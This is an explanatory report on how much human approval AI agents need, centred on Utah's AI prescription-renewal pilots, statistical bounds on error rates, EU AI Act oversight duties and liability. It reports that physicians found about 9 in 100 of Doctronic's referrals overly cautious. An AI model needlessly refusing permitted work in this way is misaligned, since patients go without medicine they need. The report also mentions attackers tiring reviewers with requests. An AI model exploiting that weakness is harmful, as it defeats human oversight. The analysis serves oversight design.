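Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible. Requiring approval only for those would produce about eight approval requests per 1,000 actions. However, the estimate comes from a model that classified each action in isolation. Some reversible actions also need approval. Someone can take down a password published by mistake, but others may already have copied it. An undo function helps only if it works and somebody notices the error in time.

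The likely harm also grows with repetition. An agent that makes the same small mistake in 10,000 records may do more damage than one that makes a single serious mistake. Limiting how many records the agent can change before a person checks its work would contain the damage without requiring approval for each record.

An agent's good record on one kind of work is weak evidence that it will do well on another, and a new version of the agent needs new evidence. Approval requirements should also be easy to restore after they are relaxed. An organization can decide beforehand which events will restore them, such as a serious error, a new model or an unfamiliar type of case.

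The amount of approval required can depend on the risk. Bengio and colleagues describe Operator, an OpenAI agent that used websites on a person's behalf. It asked for confirmation before actions with real consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. They also warn that attackers may deliberately tire reviewers with requests. Limiting the number of requests would therefore improve security as well as save people time.

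### Three prescribing pilots in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend certain rules so a company can test an AI product. It has agreed to three pilots in which AI takes over some prescribing.

The first company, Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions. The second, Legion, also handles renewals, and its AI must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects signs such as suicidality or mania. The third, Nolla Health, received approval in October 2026 to issue initial prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Its AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments.

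| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician approves before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews every decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to the 500th patient |
| Later checks | 5–10% of renewals each month | A random sample each month | A sample each week |

Legion's AI must reach more than 98% agreement with physicians in the first stage and more than 99% in the second, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. The department's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists agreement with physicians as a benchmark for Doctronic but sets no minimum.

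A Doctronic renewal works as follows:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or the bottle.
2. The software checks a prescription database for a more recent dose or schedule.
3. The AI asks whether the medicine is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness.
4. It applies clinical guidelines, then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician.

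The AI can't change a treatment or renew controlled substances. Patients and pharmacists can always ask for a physician, and patients must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals.

The approved list has about 190 drugs, from vitamin C to the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. Wrongly renewing a blood thinner could be far more harmful than wrongly renewing vitamin C, but every drug goes through the same three stages. Even if each of the first 250 patients renewed two drugs, physicians would see fewer than three renewals per drug on average. Physicians could learn much more by keeping advance approval for the riskier drugs until each group of drugs had its own record.

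### Doctronic's first results

The state published five months of data in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Out of every 100 requests, that works out as follows:

| The AI's decision | The physician's view | Requests |
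|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | about 66 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | about 6 |
| Pass to a physician | Agreed | about 19 |
| Pass to a physician | Thought it overly cautious | about 9 |

When the first physician wanted more information about a recommended renewal, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. This figure is biased in the AI's favor because only disagreements went to a second physician, which could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Both 91% and 97% are below the 98% that Legion needs to finish its first stage.

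These figures don't show how many renewals were wrong. A request for more information isn't necessarily evidence of an error, and a physician who agrees may have missed one. The sample was small, and the physicians worked with Doctronic. The state has started an independent review.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could adjust the system to approve more renewals, since physicians found some of its refusals too cautious. This could help patients, but it would weaken the evidence, because a system that approves more borderline cases may make more mistakes than the one physicians reviewed. The adjusted system should therefore repeat at least part of the first stage.

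About three months into the pilot, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk in cases of disagreement as minor-to-moderate at most. An outside security test found weaknesses that a determined user could exploit, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have strong evidence of benefits. The safety result is little evidence of how the AI would perform alone, because a physician still had to authorize every renewal.

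The pilot was still in its first stage seven months after it began. Fierce Healthcare describes the second stage as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires physicians to review the renewals of all of the next 1,000 patients retrospectively. The office can amend the plan in writing. Checking only 10% would reduce the number of patients whose renewals are reviewed in that stage from 1,000 to about 100, which is too few to reveal uncommon errors.

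### The medical board's objection

In a letter of 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. It argued that every renewal requires clinical judgment, because a physician may need to adjust the dose, look for side effects and interactions, or stop a medicine that no longer helps. It also objected to learning of the agreement only after the system was live. The agreement was signed in October 2025 and the pilot began in January, so the state had more than two months to consult the board.

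The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was approving every renewal. Officials added that the AI had to ask about the matters the board had raised, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed safety benchmarks. They also invited the board to examine the data.

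This is a good answer about the first stage, but the board mainly objects to renewals without a physician, which begin in the second stage. The state can't yet answer that objection from the pilot's data. However, the board compares the AI with a careful reassessment by a physician, while Doctronic's proposal claims that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, the pilot should compare the AI's error rate with that of ordinary renewals. The published results do not include this comparison.

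In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose reviewers find no errors in n cases. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a fairly good system will sometimes get through a short test without a mistake. The 95% upper bound is the error rate e at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

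(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05

For 100 cases, e is about 3%. For larger numbers, 3/n is a good approximation.

This assumes that reviewers find every error. If they catch only a share h, they see errors at the rate h × e, so the bound becomes

e = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / h

| Cases without a detected error | Reviewers catch all errors | They catch 60% | They catch 39% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla's first stage) | 3.0% | 4.9% | 7.6% |
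| 250 (Doctronic's first stage) | 1.2% | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| 500 (Nolla's first two stages) | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 1,250 (Doctronic's first two stages) | 0.24% | 0.40% | 0.61% |

These figures are the best results each stage could produce, not measurements of the pilots. The 60% and 39% catch rates come from the worked example and the programming experiment, and physicians checking prescriptions may catch more or fewer errors. One detected error in 100 cases would raise the first bound from 3.0% to about 4.7%.

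An error rate of a few percent might be acceptable for an acne cream if the errors are mild and patients can report problems, but probably not for a blood thinner. In the first worked example, unreviewed action required a 98.8% success rate. Establishing that rate takes about 250 cases in which reviewers find no errors if they catch every error, and about 415 if they catch 60% of them.

A short stage will also let some poor systems through. If an AI makes errors in 2% of cases and reviewers catch 60% of them, it has a 30% chance of completing 100 cases with no detected error. But ending the pilot at the first error would often reject a good system, because even an AI with an error rate of 0.5% has a 39% chance of making at least one mistake in 100 cases.

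Legion can pass its first stage with up to four disagreements between the physician and the AI in 250 requests, which is compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 3.6%. Nine disagreements in the next 1,000 requests would lower that bound to about 1.6%. But the physician and the AI can agree because they make the same mistake, so the true error rate could be higher than either figure.

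The calculation also assumes that later patients resemble the earlier ones. If the first 100 acne patients are healthy young adults, finding no errors among them is weak evidence about patients who are pregnant or take several medicines. Errors may also come in clusters. A wrong rule about one drug could affect everyone who takes it, yet go undetected if the test included none of them.

Later samples need to be large enough to detect a change. Suppose an update raises the error rate to 5% in a service that handles 1,000 renewals a month, and reviewers check 5% of them, or 50 renewals. If reviewers catch 60% of the errors they see, they have about a 22% chance of finding nothing wrong that month, while about 50 patients receive wrong renewals. Doubling the sample lowers this chance to about 5%. A small service would need to check a much larger share of its cases to get the same protection,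 so the rule should set a minimum number of cases as well as a percentage.

The programs could measure the catch rate directly by adding a few cases with known errors and stopping those cases before they reach a pharmacy. Anthropic's dangerous commands served the same purpose. Without such a test, a high agreement rate could mean either that the AI is accurate or that its reviewers have stopped looking closely.

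### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each of an AI system's outputs. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate to the system, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
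- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- intervene or stop it safely.

The measures must suit the risk, the setting and how independently the system acts. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, the Act in most cases requires two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Many medical AI tools count as high-risk, while an ordinary coding agent usually does not. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) explain in *The EU AI Act* that Article 26 requires hospitals and other users of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A tired clinician who has seconds to decide and no power to refuse would not meet that standard, even if they signed every recommendation. In a survey the paper cites, only 26%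 of hospital representatives felt ready for their duties under the Act.

The Act as passed in 2024 set August 2026 as the start of most duties for high-risk systems, and Dennstädt and colleagues used that date in June 2026. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the start to December 2027 at the latest for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to August 2028 at the latest for AI in products that other safety laws already cover, including medical devices. A hospital should confirm which date applies to its systems, but it has good reason to train its reviewers before then.

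### Who answers for an approved mistake?

In Utah, responsibility depends partly on what the physician did. The Doctronic agreement does not limit the legal remedies patients can seek from the company if its AI harms them. The state's licensing division has promised not to act against a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal, if that clinician has no direct contact with the patient or with other clinicians. This promise may not protect a careless reviewer in the first stage, because a physician who examines and approves a renewal is more than the named prescriber.

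Medical Economics (2026) reports that Doctronic also has malpractice insurance that explicitly covers the AI. The insurance makes an injured patient more likely to be compensated, but it does not determine who was at fault.

The EU's AI Act penalizes whoever failed in their own duty. Breaking the rules for high-risk systems can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A developer could be at fault for a system that nobody can stop, and a hospital for choosing an untrained reviewer. The reviewer's approval would not excuse either. Whether a patient receives compensation depends mostly on other laws. Bengio and colleagues note that methods for assigning responsibility for agents' failures are still at an early stage.

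It makes sense to hold people responsible for an error to the extent that they could have prevented it. A reviewer who ignored a clear warning should answer for that. If the screen hid the warning, or a manager allowed ten seconds per case, most of the responsibility belongs to the people who made those choices. An organization can establish responsibility more easily if it records what the reviewer saw, how long they had and whether they could refuse.

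Blame also affects how people review. A reviewer who faces punishment for every wrong approval but never for a wrong refusal will tend to refuse too much, and patients may go without medicine they need. A reviewer who faces no consequences for either mistake has little reason to look closely.
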